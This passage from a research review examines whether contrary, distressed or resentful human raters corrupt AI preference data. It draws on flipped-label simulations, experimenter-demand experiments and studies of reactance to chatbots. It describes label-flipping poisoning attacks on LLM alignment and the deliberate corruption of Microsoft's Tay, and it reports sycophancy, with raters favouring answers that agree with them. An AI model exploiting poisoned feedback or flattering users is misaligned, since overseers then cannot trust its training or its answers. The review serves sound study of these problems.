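| Prediction about distressed raters | Possible counterpart for contrary raters |
|---|---|
| The longer raters are exposed to disturbing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation | Votes against the company's preferred answers increase as a grievance builds up |
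| The trained model's comforting style is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral ones | The effect is strongest where the disliked kind of answer comes up |
| Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts | Models whose raters had different grievances differ most on the subject of those grievances |
| On distress prompts, affected models validate feelings much more than they redirect the user to help | None |
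| On borderline safety prompts, affected models offer support instead of a standard refusal | Similar, if raters oppose official caution |

The last row shows that the causes would be hard to tell apart. A model that seldom refuses could have learned this from distressed raters, from raters who resent the rules, or from a company that wanted fewer refusals. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot with 200 prompts and three successive versions of the open model Tulu 3. The pilot would test whether their measures of comforting language work, but they acknowledge it couldn't show that raters' distress was the cause.

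The arithmetic for distressed raters also applies to contrary raters, but there is less reason to expect contrary raters to all shift their labels in the same direction. Distress is assumed to make people want comfort, whereas resentful raters may not share a goal. Distressed raters are also sincere at the time, so some people would count their labels as valid.

Developers often check a reward model against labels held back from training. If those labels come from the same raters, they contain the same bias, and a reward model that has learned the bias will score well. Auditors can learn more from when labels change. If many raters shift together just after a change in the rubric or the vendor's policy, shared conditions are a likely cause, though raters may simply be following the new rubric. If labels stay stable over time after adjusting for topic, model version and rubric, that is evidence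 against a buildup of distress or resentment, but it doesn't rule out raters who were contrary from the start.

### Simulations with flipped labels

Researchers have also trained models on deliberately corrupted preference labels. Random corruption does surprisingly little harm to reward models. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced different shares of the labels with random ones and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better answer. The average score was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them random, 75.7% with half random, and 53.2%, close to chance, with all of them random.

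Random labels are often right by luck, so flipping labels should do more damage. Flipping a random 10% of them has the same effect on average as 10% of raters practicing uniform inversion. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, did this with nearly 20,000 comparisons and a small language model, using direct preference optimization. An AI judge then compared the result with a model trained on clean labels, where 50% would mean equally good:

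| Labels flipped at random | Win rate against the model trained on clean labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% |
| 20% | 41.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% |

Label flips that follow a pattern can do much more harm than random ones. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, flipping labels either at random or to favor shorter answers, as raters who oppose long answers would. With clean labels, the model identified the preferred answer 63.3% of the time. Flipping 10% of labels at random reduced that to 62.3%, while flipping 10% to favor shorter answers reduced it to 51.7%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

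Raising the length-based flips to 20% or 30% gave 54.3%, slightly better than at 10%, so the exact figures are probably noisy. Flipping labels by length may be unusually harmful, because nearly every pair of answers differs in length and a model can easily detect the difference. Raters' opposition to warnings would affect fewer comparisons.

Luo and colleagues got a similar result in simulations where the true preference was a known direction. Even with correct labels, the fitted direction was about 9 degrees off. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the error rose to 22 degrees when labels were flipped at random and to 34 degrees when the flips depended on an irrelevant feature.

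One-sided errors can do more harm than a larger number of random ones. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated three annotators who recorded adverse events in a study with a true treatment effect of 1.0. The annotator who made random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. The other two were more accurate overall, but each missed events in only one of the two groups, and their estimates were 0.37 and 1.43. The simulation did not involve AI training, but it shows how a contrary rater who is accurate on ordinary questions could still distort what a model learns.

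The damage also depends on the training method. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance that a label was flipped depended on the answers. Ordinary direct preference optimization was among the methods that deteriorated fastest, while losses designed to resist flipped labels held up better.

These experiments show how a given share of bad labels affects fairly small models. Because software flipped the labels in all of them, they can't show how many bad labels real raters produce.

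### Why a deliberate attacker is an upper bound

Security researchers study a more dangerous rater, who flips labels to give a model a particular behavior. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) assumes an annotator who can see the whole labeled dataset and change the labels but not the answers. This attacker can often achieve the same effect as earlier attacks with fewer flips. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) finds limits to such attacks in a simplified training setup. The minimum number of flips grows at least in proportion to the size of the change the attacker needs to force on the training, and some changes are impossible within a fixed number of flips.

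An ideal attacker picks the most effective set of label flips. A contrary rater might pick the same set by luck but could never find a better one. If the best 1,000 flips can't produce a given change in the model, then 1,000 votes from contrary raters can't either.

Most contrary raters would fall far short of that limit. They see only the comparisons they are given, don't know what the model will learn from them, and may waste their votes on pairs that make no difference. Many have no particular result in mind, and some of their votes cancel out.

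The comparison holds only for equal numbers of flipped labels, but a grievance that spreads through a workforce could produce many more contrary labels than a lone attacker.

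## Experiments on whether participants defy the researcher

Simulations with flipped labels show how a given share of contrary raters would affect a model, but not how large that share is. Researchers can estimate it by telling people what the researcher hopes they will do and counting how many do the opposite. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have run many such experiments, usually because they worried that participants try too hard to please. The participants didn't compare AI answers, but most did small online tasks for pay, so their situation was more like a rater's than that of the students in the classic studies.

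### Asking for a favor

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2017), De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth ran seven experiments with about 19,000 people in the United States. Around 16,000 came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for money, and the rest came from a representative online panel. The experiments used 11 standard tasks, such as making a risky investment or alternately pressing two keys for ten minutes.

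In one task, the dictator game, a participant decides how much of $1 to give to a stranger. The researchers told some participants that they would "do us a favor" by giving more than they normally would, and told others the same about giving less. The first group gave 43 cents on average and the second gave 25. The researchers also tried a weaker cue, saying only that they expected people to give more, or less, than normal. Those groups gave 38 and 32 cents on average.

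To compare tasks, the researchers measured each gap in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's choices normally vary. The strong requests produced gaps from about 0.25 standard deviations, for key-pressing with a bonus, to about 1, for returning money to a partner who had trusted the participant with it. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018), the published version, gives an average gap of 0.13 for the weak cues. A random person from the group expected to go high would go higher than a random person from the other group about 54% of the time with a gap of 0.13 and 76% of the time with a gap of 1, where 50% would mean no effect.

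Participants responded about as strongly to the requests whether they played for real or hypothetical money. Attentive participants responded more than inattentive ones, which makes sense because they were more likely to notice the request. MTurk workers responded about as much as the representative panel, even though needing good approval ratings to get more work might have made them especially eager to please.

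### Bounds on what people would do anyway

De Quidt and colleagues wanted to know what people would choose if they had no idea what the researcher wanted. Nobody can observe that choice directly, because participants may always be guessing. The solution was to push people hard in both directions and assume that their natural choice lies somewhere between the results:

$$a^- \le a \le a^+$$

Here *a* is the average natural choice, *a*<sup>−</sup> the average when the researchers ask for less, and *a*<sup>+</sup> the average when they ask for more. In the dictator game, the natural gift would be between 25 and 43 cents.

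The method can also test whether an experimental result holds under the worst possible interference. In the key-pressing task, only some participants earned a bonus for their score. The researchers asked some people with the bonus to work less hard and some people without it to work harder. Those with the bonus still scored about 175 points higher. When the requests were reversed, the difference was about 950 points. The true effect of the bonus should be between those figures, so the bonus did increase effort.

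This reasoning depends on two assumptions. The request has to be at least as clear a signal as any hints already present in the experiment, and it has to move people in the requested direction. De Quidt and colleagues express the second assumption with a simple model of what a participant gets from a choice *a*:

$$U(a) = v(a) + \varphi\, a\, E[h]$$

*v*(*a*) is the value of the choice to the participant apart from the researcher's wishes, such as the money he keeps. *E*[*h*] is his belief about what the researcher wants, from −1 (certainly a low choice) to 1 (certainly a high one). φ (phi) measures how much he wants to please the researcher. It is zero for someone who doesn't care and negative for a defier, who moves in the opposite direction from what the researcher asks.

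The same idea applies to preference labels. A rater who wants to please the company would in effect add a bonus to the score of the answer the company seems to favor, while a defier would subtract the same penalty as in targeted opposition.

If there were no defiers, the bounds would hold for every participant, but the method only requires *average* choices to move as requested. Suppose nine people each give 10 cents more when asked and one gives 10 cents less. The average gift still rises by 8 cents, compared with 10 if everyone complied, so the upper bound is only slightly lower. In the simplest version of the model, the bounds on the average hold as long as the average φ is not negative.

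In every task that included a group given no request, the strong requests moved the average in the requested direction. The weak cues produced two small exceptions, neither statistically significant.

### Counting the defiers

In most of these experiments each person received only one version of the instructions, so nobody could tell who had defied them. De Quidt and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment with 1,002 MTurk workers. Each worker played the dictator game or an investment game once without a request and then again with a strong one, so the researchers could see whether each person's choice changed.

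| Game and request | Moved as asked | Moved the opposite way |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, give more | 67% | 2.6% |
| Dictator game, give less | 52% | 3.4% |
| Investment game, invest more | 59% | 6.5% |
| Investment game, invest less | 64% | 5.9% |

When the researchers asked for larger gifts, 180 of 266 people complied and 7 defied. When they asked for larger investments, 146 of 247 complied and 16 defied (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, *Online Appendix*). Across both groups, compliers outnumbered defiers by about 14 to 1. The remaining participants, about a third, made the same choice twice. Correcting the bounds for defiers barely changed them. The range for the dictator game went from 19–38 cents to 18–39 cents.

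These are the best available figures on individual defiance, but they are rough. The experiment had no group that played twice without a request, so participants who just changed their minds between rounds would count as compliers or defiers, depending on which way they moved. Some PRISM raters were inconsistent in the same way. Some of the 7 and the 16 may therefore not have wanted to oppose anyone.

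Other defiers may be missing from the count, because a participant who gave nothing in the first round could not give less in the second. De Quidt and colleagues also point out that people who have already made a choice may want to appear consistent, or to hide or show off their defiance.

### Attempts to change an experiment's conclusion

Strong requests don't always have such large effects. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (*The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, 2024) made the same kind of request to 236 students at an economics laboratory in Pittsburgh, 756 MTurk workers and 732 people on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. Each person made eight decisions about lotteries, delayed payments and donations. The requests moved choices by an average of only about 0.1 standard deviations in each pool, and the laboratory students hardly reacted to requests for lower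 choices.

The researchers asked whether a dishonest experimenter could use such requests to reverse a known result. A food bank, for instance, receives more money if a sponsor matches every dollar donated. Among the students, the food bank received $8.92 on average without matching and $17.54 with it. The researchers then compared students who had matching and were asked to give less with students who had no matching and were asked to give more. The food bank still received $6.20 more with matching.

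None of the effects with a clear direction disappeared, but the requests created a false result in the two larger online samples, in a test of impatience where the true effect was close to zero. As in the arithmetic for preference labels, a small influence changed the result only where the comparison was nearly tied.

### Revealing the hypothesis, and paying people to confirm it

Political scientists usually care less about individual choices than about the difference between two groups. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published experiments while telling some participants what the research was meant to show. They ran five surveys with more than 12,000 people in total, on MTurk and through the survey company Qualtrics:

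| Survey | Participants | Experiments repeated | What some participants learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk, January 2017 | 1,395 | Racist rally, partisan news | A hint or the full hypothesis |
| MTurk, March 2017 | 1,635 | Job applicant, partisan news | One of two opposite hypotheses |
| MTurk, January 2018 | 1,874 | Use of force, welfare | The hypothesis, with or without a bonus for confirming it |
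| Qualtrics, February 2018 | 2,374 | Partisan news | The same |
| Qualtrics, April 2018 | 5,550 | Racist rally, use of force, welfare | The same |

In the rally experiment, participants read an article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and said how willing they were to allow it. One of the two versions of the article emphasized the group's right to free speech, and earlier research had found that this made readers more tolerant. Once participants knew the hypothesis, the difference in tolerance between the versions should grow if they wanted to please the researchers and shrink if they wanted to spoil the study.

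Without a bonus, knowing the hypothesis made no reliable difference in any of the five experiments. The only borderline result was a sign of defiance in the first partisan news experiment, where people who knew that the researchers expected them to choose news sources friendly to their own party did so somewhat less often. The effect did not reappear in the second survey, so it may well have been due to chance.

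Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants 25 cents if their answers supported the hypothesis. They reasoned that hardly anyone would turn down money just to defy a researcher. If the bonus led to more supportive answers, participants must have been able to give them before but hadn't bothered. If it didn't, they probably didn't know how.

On MTurk, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in the use-of-force experiment and by about 5 in the welfare experiment. It had no detectable effect in the Qualtrics samples, where participants paid less attention. Mummolo and Peterson conclude that most participants can't produce the result a researcher wants, even if they know what it is.

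Participants who want to sabotage a study should have the same difficulty. Someone who reads only the free-speech article has to work out that other people read a different version, and that being *less* tolerant would therefore count against the hypothesis. People who rate AI answers see both answers, so if they know which kind the company wants, they can oppose it with one click.

The partisan news experiment most resembles a preference comparison. Participants saw two news items, each with a headline and a source such as Fox News or MSNBC, and picked the one they would rather read. In the second survey, the researchers told some participants that they expected people to prefer friendly sources, and told others that they expected people to prefer critical ones. Neither statement measurably changed the choices, although participants could easily have defied the researchers.

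### Small averages and hidden groups

*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) recruited 2,252 people on Prolific, repeated the weak version of the dictator game and added two other tasks. In one, participants imagined being a veterinarian who infects animals for medical research and decided whether to quit. In the other, they rated how warmly they felt toward people who shared their politics, before and after seeing images that flashed by too fast to have much effect.

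The cues changed what people believed about each study. In the dictator game, 57% of people told to expect larger gifts thought that larger gifts were the hypothesis, compared with 7% of those told to expect smaller ones. But the two groups gave similar amounts, 35 and 31 cents, and people who received no cue gave 32 cents. Across the three experiments, both kinds of cue had an average effect of about 0.04 standard deviations in the expected direction. The data make an average effect above 0.2 standard deviations very unlikely.

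The sample may have favored cooperative people. Woodley and colleagues accepted only participants with approval ratings above 99% and more than 500 completed tasks. They note that a lower cutoff would have changed little, because Prolific removes most people whose ratings fall below 97%. People who habitually sabotage studies might therefore have been screened out before this one.

An average effect near zero can also mean that two groups moved in opposite directions. In the veterinarian task, 58% of participants quit when the researchers said they expected more quitting, and 53% quit when they said they expected less. This could mean that 5% of people complied and everybody else ignored the cue, but the same percentages would result if 47% complied and 42% defied. The share of defiers can't be higher than 42% because defiers stay in the job when the researchers say they expect more quitting,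 and only 42% of the participants who were told this stayed.

Woodley and colleagues looked for separate groups of compliers and defiers in the political task, where they had two ratings from each person. If some people felt warmer and others colder, the average might not change but the ratings should spread out. The standard deviation was 6.6 points among people told the images would reduce warmth, compared with 4.4 among those told to expect no effect, but the spread didn't increase among people told the images would raise warmth. The researchers also fitted statistical models that allowed for up to seven types of participant, and found no such groups. The extra spread remains unexplained, and a few people with unusually large changes could have caused it.

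Researchers can sometimes learn a little about hidden defiers from an ordinary experiment with one observation per person. Christy and Kowalski (2024), in *Counting Defiers*, illustrate this with a doctor who has six patients who smoke. The doctor picks three at random and offers them money to quit. Two of those three quit, and so does one of the three who got no offer.

The simplest explanation is that the money would help two of the six patients quit and harm none. But it may be that the money would help four and put off the other two, defiers who would have quit without the offer. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six patients are offered money. The result the doctor saw would occur in 8 of them under the simple explanation and in 12 if there are two defiers. The result therefore fits slightly better with two defiers than with none, even though the average effect is the same.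 Christy and Kowalski acknowledge that such evidence is weak, and with six patients it is certainly too weak to act on.

The example also shows that the word "defier" can mislead. The two patients count as defiers because the offer of money had the opposite of its intended effect, perhaps by weakening their own motivation to quit, not because they have a grudge against the doctor.

De Quidt and colleagues' experiment is better evidence against large hidden groups because it recorded each person's choice before and after a request. Only 3% to 6% moved against the request, and many more should have done so if 42% of people secretly opposed researchers' wishes. However, the experiment used different tasks and a more forceful request, so it can't rule out a larger share elsewhere.

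### When the effect runs backward

In some studies, participants move away from the stated hypothesis on average. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers had deliberately told participants what to expect. The average effect was 0.21 standard deviations toward the hypothesis, but results varied so much that the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from 0.89 toward it to 0.46 away from it. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the reported spread, roughly a quarter would point away from the hypothesis.

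That doesn't mean a quarter of participants are defiers, or even that participants in those studies meant to defy anyone. Some negative results are probably chance. In the Pittsburgh laboratory, one request significantly moved the price students demanded for a lottery ticket in the wrong direction. Winichakul and colleagues tested 16 such effects in that sample (eight decisions, each with a request to go higher or lower), and about one in 20 tests will be significant by chance.

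Participants can also misunderstand the cue. In one of de Quidt and colleagues' experiments, the researchers asked people outright to give more in the dictator game, yet 35% later said the researchers wanted to find small gifts. Perhaps they hadn't read the request properly, or they suspected a trick. Anyone who gave less because they believed the researchers wanted small gifts would have been trying to help.

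Others may overcorrect while trying to be honest, as Orne suspected. Someone who learns that an article is meant to make him more tolerant might discount it too much and end up less tolerant than if he had read it without knowing its purpose.

The clearest backfire that Woodley and colleagues cite involves regular players of violent video games, who understated their own aggression when they believed researchers were trying to link such games to aggression. This looks more like true opposition, because the players had a reason to want the hypothesis to fail. They may have been defending their hobby and reputation rather than trying to annoy the researchers, but either motive would distort the data.

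This also suggests that contrary ratings are more likely when raters care about the result. Few people care whether a study finds that strangers give away 32 cents or 38, but a professional illustrator comparing AI-generated pictures, or a rater with strong political views judging answers about an election, has more at stake. A low rate of defiance in money games may therefore be a poor guide to how such raters behave.

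### Attitudes toward the person asking

In a 2008 experiment by Nichols and Maner, an assistant secretly working with the researchers told participants the supposed hypothesis. How far participants went along with it depended on their attitudes toward the experimenter and the experiment. This supports the idea that resentment weakens cooperation, but a less cooperative participant might just stop helping, without acting against the hypothesis.

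The study most similar to AI rating is *Yours is Better!* (2012), by Dell and colleagues. They interviewed people in Bangalore, India, and asked them to choose between two versions of a technology that were in fact identical. Participants were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the version they thought the interviewer had developed, and about five times as likely when the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator.

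These were effectively preference labels, and they strongly favored the researcher. Politeness probably explains much of this, since the developer was apparently sitting across the table. Contractors who rate answers through a website seldom meet the people who built the model, so they have less reason to be polite.

### Short experiments and long jobs

Experimental economists now worry fairly little about participants who try to please them. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that the potential impact is limited and that good design normally addresses it. But they define the problem as a misguided attempt to confirm the hypothesis, so their conclusion doesn't directly cover participants who want to refute it.

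If about 5% of AI raters consistently opposed what the company wanted, the effect on most comparisons would be small. A company's preferred answer with 55% honest support would still win with 52% of the votes. In practice, raters who go along with the company would probably more than make up the difference, so if raters can see which answer the company hopes will win, the labels should lean toward that answer.

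But a contractor's situation differs from a participant's in ways that could raise or lower that 5%. De Quidt and colleagues measured defiance in people who did two short tasks and had not taken part in their earlier experiments. The researchers never rejected anyone's work, so these participants had little time or cause to develop a grievance. A contractor may spend months under the same manager, with changing rules and the risk of losing the job. Supervision should discourage open defiance, but contractors could also come to resent it and learn which comparisons nobody checks.

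The request also has a different meaning in AI feedback. Participants told to "give more than you normally would" have to set aside their own preference, and a researcher who wants to know that preference counts compliance as a bias. Under rating guidelines, people are often supposed to judge by the company's standards instead of their own, so compliance is expected. A contractor who ignores a rule about caution might be acting out of defiance, or might sincerely believe that the rule leads to bad answers.

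A single request also can't show whether defiance is a stable habit. If 5% of a project's labels are contrary, one rater in 20 might oppose the company all the time, or every rater might have a bad day one day in 20 and oppose it then. The average effect on the data could be the same, but the company could find and remove habitual opponents, whereas removing raters wouldn't work if all of them were occasionally contrary.

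Experiments outside laboratories could help settle this, but there have been few. A 2012 systematic review, *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, found no high-quality experimental data on the subject. The later online experiments fill part of the gap, but none followed the same workers for months. The most direct test would be to randomly assign raters different hints about what the company wants, and to repeat this at intervals as they gain experience and some lose patience.

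## Experiments on people who judge, follow or train AI

Participants in the demand experiments could defy only a researcher, whereas a rater can also react against the model, perhaps because its answer sounds bossy or it has just refused a harmless request. Researchers have seldom studied this with preference labels, but they have measured how people react to advice, to refusals and to learning that an AI wrote a text. The clearest case of people doing the opposite of what an adviser recommends comes from marketing research done long before chatbots were common.

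### Advice that produces the opposite choice

Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, ran four experiments with 438 students at the University of Pennsylvania. In three of them, the students compared four granola bars. Bar C scored 9 out of 10 for taste and had 220 calories. Bar B was worse on both counts, so C's only serious rival was bar A. Before choosing, each student read a recommendation, such as a statement that *Health and Fitness* magazine had tried the bars and strongly recommended against C. The fourth experiment used small cars and *Car and Driver* magazine.

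| Experiment | Students | Chose the attractive option after advice for it | Chose it after advice against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, granola bars | Advice from the magazine | 71% | 93% |
| 1, granola bars | Advice from a shopper in a taste test | 60% | 59% |
| 2, granola bars | Might receive the bar they chose | 65% | 95% |
| 2, granola bars | Might receive a random bar | 75% | 44% |
| 3, granola bars | More prone to reactance | 53% | 79% |
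| 3, granola bars | Less prone to reactance | 63% | 36% |
| 4, cars | More prone to reactance | 47% | 92% |
| 4, cars | Less prone to reactance | 53% | 52% |

Students ignored the shopper but reacted against the magazine. In the last two experiments, the Hong scale of proneness to reactance distinguished those who reacted against the advice from those who didn't, which it usually does less well. The groups were small, with about 16 students each in the first experiment and 20 to 30 in the others. No experiment had a group without advice, so the percentages can't show how far either recommendation moved people from what they would have chosen without it.

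These students also weren't choosing a bar they thought was worse. In the first experiment, 124 of 130 chose bar A or bar C, the two good ones. In the second, the students who expected to get their choice and went against the magazine's advice rated their confidence in that choice at 9.5 out of 10. The advice seems to have strengthened a real liking for C, whereas a rater with a contrary motive votes against his own judgment.

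The second experiment matters most for AI feedback. Students went against the magazine's advice if they might receive the bar they chose, but leaned toward it if they might get a random one. Chatbot users who pick between two replies may be more inclined to resist being steered than contractors who compare answers to someone else's question, because only the users get to keep the reply they choose.

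### Advice from a chatbot

People who use a chatbot have usually asked for its advice, which should make them more receptive to it. *The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes*, a pair of studies on advice between people, found that recipients thought unsolicited advice less useful and were less likely to act on it. But chatbots often add advice nobody requested, such as a paragraph on food waste when someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge.

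In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) measured reactance to an AI more directly. They recruited people with negative attitudes toward Covid vaccines and asked each to describe a Covid conspiracy theory they believed. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 then argued against it for three rounds. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and told others that it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. A control group chatted with the model about the fire department. The final sample had 554 people.

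Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "The AI [or The other person] tried to force their opinion on me." Those who knew they were debating an AI felt a greater threat to their freedom, by 0.26 standard deviations. A random person from the AI group would feel more threatened than one from the human group about 57% of the time. The AI group also reported slightly more arguing back, but that difference could be due to chance.

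On average, these people's confidence in their conspiracy theory fell by 7 points out of 100 in the AI group and by about 13 in the human group, while it rose by just under 1 point in the control group. Reactance theory would predict that some of them became more attached to their theory. A minority in the AI group could have, because individual changes in that group varied widely.

Ballot and colleagues estimated that the gap between the two groups arose mainly because people thought the "human" more neutral. The estimated contribution of perceived threat to freedom was small and statistically uncertain. These results are evidence that people find an AI somewhat pushier than a person who writes in the same way, but not that they defy it.

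### Refusals

A refusal takes away something the user wanted, so it seems likely to trigger reactance. People do dislike refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions with answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some answers were correct, some were deliberately false, and for most participants two or four of the 18 were refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

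Refusals without a reason scored about 1.2, close to the bottom of the scale. On average, refusals scored 1.9 points lower than answers, counting true and false answers together. Participants preferred even false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. A short reason, such as that the system had found conflicting information, raised a refusal's score to 1.9 when there were only two refusals, but made no reliable difference when there were four.

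Reactance isn't needed to explain these results. An answer that says only "I'm unable to answer that question" is useless, so even a calm person would score it low. If the refusals had made people want to punish the system, they might have marked down its other answers too, but satisfaction with those answers was the same whether or not the system ever refused. However, people with a strong need for definite answers did rate refusing systems worse overall.

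Those refusals cited a lack of knowledge, but a refusal on grounds of safety or morality also implies something about the person who asked. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested such refusals with 480 people, who gave 3,840 ratings. Each participant played eight roles, four with a harmless motive and four with a harmful one. For a request for classic jokes, the participant played either a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or someone looking for jokes that could offend people.

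The replies ranged from a flat refusal to full help, with three options in between: a refusal with reasons, an offer of something related, and "partial compliance," which gives general information without actionable details. Flat refusals scored worst. Partial compliance lowered scores on measures such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the model again by less than half as much, even though the user still didn't get what he asked for. This fits reactance, because the user is never told "no," but it also fits the simpler explanation that some information is more useful than none.

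Participants assigned a harmful role also preferred full help, and they reacted more negatively to a justified refusal than participants in a harmless role did to an unjustified one. They were only acting, so this is weak evidence about real wrongdoers, but it shows that a preference can be sincere and still be one that a company shouldn't train on.

Zheng and colleagues also scored the replies with five public reward models and GPT-4o. The models often ranked partial compliance lowest among the ways of not complying, and several ranked a flat refusal first when the motive was harmful. If raters' irritation with refusals had dominated the training data, partial compliance should have scored higher and flat refusals lower. But developers select and filter that data, so the scores aren't a direct record of what raters felt.

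### The same words under a human or an AI label

A person who resents AI might mark down an answer just for being AI-written. Researchers can test this by giving people the same text under different labels. Ballot and colleagues' experiment comes close to this test, because the same model argued with the same instructions under both labels. The AI label reduced the model's effect on beliefs by 5.9 points, or 0.30 standard deviations.

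That result has weaknesses. The researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their "human" partner was human, which may have left the more trusting ones in that group. They also told the model to write like a person, which made its replies less polite than usual, and people may have found that odder in an AI. Boissin and colleagues had earlier run nearly the same experiment on conspiracy theories of all kinds and found no meaningful difference between the labels. Ballot and colleagues suspect that people have grown warier of chatbots since then, particularly about their health.

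Other experiments also disagree about the effect of an AI label. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) state their result in their title, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. But according to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, studies by Ji and Zhang found that the label "AI-written" made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though good arguments made up for part of the loss. Ballot and colleagues cite experiments in which the label helped, with partisan Republicans rating news and fact-checks as less biased when they were credited to an AI.

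*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarizes the broadest comparison of AI and human communicators, a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 people. The two were equally good at changing perceptions, attitudes and behavior, and AI was worse only at changing what people said they intended to do. If people generally wanted to do the opposite of what an AI recommends, the gap would have been larger.

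Raters can also have good reason to give a lower rating when they see a label. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, a label on a post with an AI-generated image reduced belief in the post's main claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Someone who learns that a photo of a flooded airport is AI-generated should be less sure that the airport flooded.

Even a strong dislike of AI would have little effect on most preference labels, because raters usually compare two AI answers and the dislike counts equally against both, like the fixed penalty in the model of targeted opposition. It would matter if a human wrote one of the answers and the rater could tell. It would also matter when people rate a single answer, because they could give it a thumbs-down just for coming from an AI.

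### Choosing differently to teach an AI

People also change their choices when they know that an AI will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) used the ultimatum game in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half supposedly from other people and half from an AI. They received 5% of their earnings from one round as a bonus, so turning down $3 could cost them 15 cents.

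In the first experiment, the researchers told 110 people that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session, and told 103 others nothing about training. The first group rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3). The reported statistics imply a gap of roughly 0.36 standard deviations.

These people may just have wanted better offers next time. So in the second experiment, some participants learned that only other people would face the AI. They too rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by roughly 0.7 standard deviations, and about as many as people who were training an AI for themselves.

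In five later experiments, reported in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), the same researchers confirmed that people changed their behavior whether or not they could benefit. The change persisted when participants played again, even though the researchers told them that their responses would not be used for training. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a sign that participants had formed a new habit.

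Participants gave up small sums to teach the AI something they believed in. This strategic teaching is similar to the strategic rating of blunt and cautious answers described earlier. Rejecting an offer can also be spiteful, since it costs the proposer money, but participants didn't treat AI proposers any worse than human ones. If they had wanted to ruin the AI, they could instead have taught it to be greedy by accepting $1, or confused it by rejecting $6.

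People can use the same influence maliciously. Treiman and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter conversations in 2016. Users deliberately taught it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

The word "strategic" may suggest too much calculation. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025) reversed the roles, so that participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals. Accepting unfair offers was more profitable because it paid participants immediately and taught the AI to accept such offers later. Participants still rejected them, and Treiman and colleagues concluded that people were relying more on intuition than on deliberation. In the 2023 experiments, some people in the training groups may also have acted more fairly because they felt watched, since a picture of a webcam reminded them that an AI was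 learning from them.

Whatever the motive, the responses no longer show what people would ordinarily do. Someone who would normally take $3 over nothing now takes nothing, so an AI that treats this choice as an ordinary preference will underestimate how much people like $3. This may not be a problem for a company that trains a chatbot, because it usually asks raters how the model *should* answer. But votes meant to teach the model will mislead a company that wants to know which answers raters would prefer to receive.

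People aren't always this fair to AI partners. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants in five games made choices that lowered payoffs more often when their partner was an AI. Some of this could be caution, since people might sensibly hand over less money to a partner they don't trust. In Treiman and colleagues' study, the partners were anonymous outlines on a screen, which may have made it hard for participants to feel anything about them.

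### The pull toward agreement and confidence

In the best-known studies, answers that agreed with the user or sounded confident did well, though they should have done badly if contrarian motives were common among raters. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that whether an answer matched the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

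Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, studied how a confident tone relates to human ratings. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with hidden instructions to sound authoritative or uncertain. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the texts, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the texts were. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. Good texts may simply sound more confident, so the correlation alone doesn't show that a confident tone leads people to give higher ratings.

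Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and found that the crowdworkers had missed many factual errors, particularly in assertive answers. In their analysis of the overall quality scores, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

Both studies used models that are now old, and later results are more mixed. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, public reward models scored responses that corrected the user's mistake above responses that agreed with it on most prompts. Nahar and colleagues' participants rated false answers 0.8 points less accurate than true ones on a five-point scale, even though GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the false answers fluently.

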